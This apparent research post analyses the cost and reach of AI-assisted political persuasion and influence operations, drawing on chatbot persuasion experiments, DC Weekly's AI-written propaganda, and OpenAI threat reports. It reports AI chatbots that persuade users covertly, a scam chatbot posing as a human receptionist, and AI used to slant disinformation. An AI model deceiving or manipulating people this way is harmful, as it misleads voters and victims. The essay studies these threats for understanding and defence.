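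A propagandist doesn't need enormous output to reach many people. In 2016, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at their busiest, or two to three each. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives an estimate that they reached 126 million Facebook users, and notes that researchers still debate what effect this had.

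#### Who gains from not needing staff

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues are sceptical about AI's overall effect on politics, but in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* they make an exception for actors with little capacity, who can now produce content and monitor others with far fewer people.

*Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* gives two examples of who may benefit from cheaper production: foreign intelligence officials whose staff don't speak the language of the country they want to influence, and a poorly funded candidate who can't pay for advertisements or find volunteers to talk to voters. Companies that sell influence services may benefit too. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, which detects disinformation and so has a commercial interest in the threat, told Axios that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services (*Foreign disinformation enters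 AI-powered era*, 2025). But more firms offering them wouldn't necessarily persuade more people.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They first measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 participants.

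In the first experiment, people either watched a three-minute video of a teacher or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay. Each raised the share of people in favor by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. Whether the chatbot claimed to be a human or said it was an AI made no significant difference. The second experiment used 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements, a newer Claude model and three issues. Again, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the video.

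The researchers then estimated the cost of persuading one voter, meaning one extra person who still supports the policy about a month later. They did not measure votes. For the advertisement, they assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views on YouTube, based on what campaign professionals had recently paid. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers assumed that only 1 percent of the 5-point effect would remain. That gives one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

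For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta, $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey platform (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 |

#### If more or fewer people agree to talk

The advertisement that offered payment shows how much the result depends on people's willingness to talk. It cost $96.35 and reached 8,253 people, or about 1.2 cents each. Of these, 102 people (1.24 percent) wrote at least one message to the chatbot. The researchers also spent $168 on gift cards, or $1.65 per conversation, and about 5 cents per conversation on running the model. With an effect of 5 points, or 0.05, the calculation is:

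**cost per persuaded voter = (cost per viewer ÷ share who talk + payment + cost of running the model) ÷ 0.05**

The next table keeps everything except the share who talk the same. The last column leaves out the payment.

| Share of viewers who talk | Cost per persuaded voter, with payment | Without payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $267 | $234 |
| 0.5% | $81 | $48 |
| 1.24% (observed with payment) | $53 | $20 |
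| 5% | $39 | $6 |
| 20% | $35 | $2 |

The cost can't fall below about $34 when people are paid to talk, however willing they are, but it falls almost proportionally as more people talk without payment. Fewer people talk when they aren't paid, though. Assuming Meta charged the same per viewer for both advertisements, only about 0.3 percent of those who saw the one offering no payment started a conversation, roughly a quarter of the share who did so for a dollar.

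A conversation may not have its full effect if the person writes only one message, since the typical participant in the experiments wrote four. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the estimate with payment from $53 to $73.

#### The assumption that favours the chatbot

The comparison treats the two formats unequally. The researchers cut the advertisement's effect to 1 percent of what they measured but did not reduce the chatbot's effect. They had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside a survey, and 1 percent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 percent, which would lower the advertisement's cost from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. At $50 per 1,000 views, the advertisement is cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it keeps more than about 2 percent of its effect.

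People who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end, so the chatbot's estimated effect might need a smaller reduction. Some reduction still seems necessary because the transcripts suggested that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta. The researchers acknowledge that they could be overstating the chatbot's real effect, so their estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

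They also conclude that advertisements are easier to scale, but their figures show a smaller difference than this suggests. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, which is nearly the same share of viewers. The Meta figure is probably too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations, and the share who respond could fall as the audience grows. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even talking to all of them would persuade just 5,500.

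#### Better chatbots lower the cost, but only so far

Newer models did better against advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. On tuition for immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement from the 2025 experiments, after adjusting for differences between the participants.

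The newer chatbots also wrote far more, a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment and 757 in the second, compared with 258 and 281 in the 2025 experiments. This fits the idea that AI persuades more by saying more, but the models and instructions also differed. Telling the models to persuade with information made no clear difference overall, and in the second experiment it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. That fits poorly with the view that factual claims are the main reason for AI's advantage.

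If the chatbots' roughly 50 percent advantage over the video lasted, the estimated cost would fall from $53 to $35. Raising the share of people willing to talk without payment from 0.5 to 5 percent would cut the cost much more, from $48 to $6. Tappin's argument thus seems to hold for chatbots too, since willingness to talk can plausibly vary tenfold and persuasiveness probably can't vary that much.

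### Messages sent, replies received and opinions changed

Professional campaigners in the United States have been using AI to speed up traditional electioneering ahead of the 2026 elections, according to thenote.app's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. One obvious use is answering voters who reply to a campaign's text messages. Campaigns have long been able to send texts in bulk, but someone had to write each reply.

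A campaign can text many people and change few opinions. Suppose it texts a million voters and 3 percent reply. Half of the replies only ask the campaign to stop, which leaves 15,000 conversations. If each conversation has the same 5-point lasting effect as in the experiments, the campaign persuades 750 people, or fewer than one in a thousand of those it texted.

A company that sells such a service can truthfully advertise a million messages and 30,000 replies without knowing whether anyone changed their mind. Without a control group, its case studies can only support claims about activity. Comparing people who replied with people who didn't would not solve this, because those who replied were probably more interested or sympathetic to begin with.

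Even a proper experiment could easily miss the effect, because in this example support among everyone texted would rise by only 0.075 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, researchers would need to survey roughly seven million people in each group. They would need far fewer if they waited until people replied and then randomly gave them either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. The campaign could then multiply the result by the number of people who talk, to avoid mistaking a good result among a few thousand willing voters for an effect on the whole electorate.

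### Reaching people who already use chatbots

Some people already talk to AI before anyone tries to persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* calls the hundreds of millions who use such tools each week a captive audience. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect language models to affect elections as the models increasingly replace search engines.

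This weakens the argument from limited attention. An assistant doesn't need to interrupt anyone, because the user has asked it a question and wants to read the answer. Without the advertising and payment costs in the earlier calculation, only the 5 cents for running the model remains, and the cost per persuaded voter falls to $1.

Chatbots could also persuade many people. If 1 percent of those 121 million daily users had one persuasive conversation about the same issue, with the same lasting effect as in the experiments, about 60,000 people would change their view. That is slightly more than the estimate for showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults, and it could happen in a day. But the users live in many countries, and the chatbots would all have to argue for the same side.

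Few persuaders can use this route. A campaign doesn't control what a popular assistant tells its users, so it would have to build its own chatbot and recruit people to talk to it, which brings back the problem of getting people's attention. The companies that run assistants have this control, and so does a government that can tell them what to do. Nyhan and colleagues, despite their general scepticism, warn that state control over AI development could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology.

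It is also uncertain how strongly an assistant could persuade users without their noticing. The AI shopping assistant that hid its intentions was much less effective than the one that promoted books openly. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that anyone persuaded in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign. Opposing messages offer less protection on subjects that nobody else is arguing about, or where everyone relies on the same assistant.

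### What influence operations have done with AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after it switched to AI on 20 September 2023. They examined 22,889 articles published between April and November of that year.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers compared it with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the gain. They can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time, for example by hiring people.

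Even before the switch, the site spent little on writing because it mostly copied articles from other outlets and replaced their names with its own. AI let it reword articles and give them a chosen slant, so it could draw on Fox News and Russian-language state media as well as the highly partisan sites it had used before. Notes from the model, left in some articles by mistake, show that the operators told it to criticize US support for the war in Ukraine. The operators also used AI to score articles, presumably to decide which ones to use.

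To measure the range of topics, the researchers estimated how each article's text was divided among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of that division, which is higher when the text is spread more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics. This doesn't directly measure variety across the site, since a site with a hundred articles, each on a different subject, would score zero. However, the site's subjects did change, with more coverage of guns, crime and international news. The increase for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

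In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Publishing 2.4 times as many would therefore have 2.4 times the influence only if each article still found as many readers. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look genuine, so that its invented stories would seem more credible. One invented story, about yachts supposedly bought by Ukraine's president, spread through tens of thousands of social media posts, some by members of the US Congress. Much of its audience therefore came through people sharing it, which the larger number of background articles can't explain by itself.

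OpenAI's reports also show high output with uncertain reach. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that probably originated in China and used ChatGPT to write posts for invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and to help automate logins on several platforms. OpenAI rated another operation, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs", in the lowest category of a scale for how far influence operations spread, because it found activity on only one platform and no sign that the posts had spread further. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel.

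These reports can't show how common or effective such operations are overall, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models and can report only on the accounts it catches. An operation that runs an openly available model on its own computers wouldn't appear in OpenAI's records.

AI hasn't always replaced staff. The February 2026 report describes a Chinese effort against critics at home and abroad that seems to have employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts, along with locally run AI models. ChatGPT refused when a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help.

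The same report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that comes closer to what Nyhan and colleagues expect for actors with few staff. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers later took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. AI helped them hold more conversations, in a language their supervisors didn't speak, but they still had to buy advertisements to find victims.
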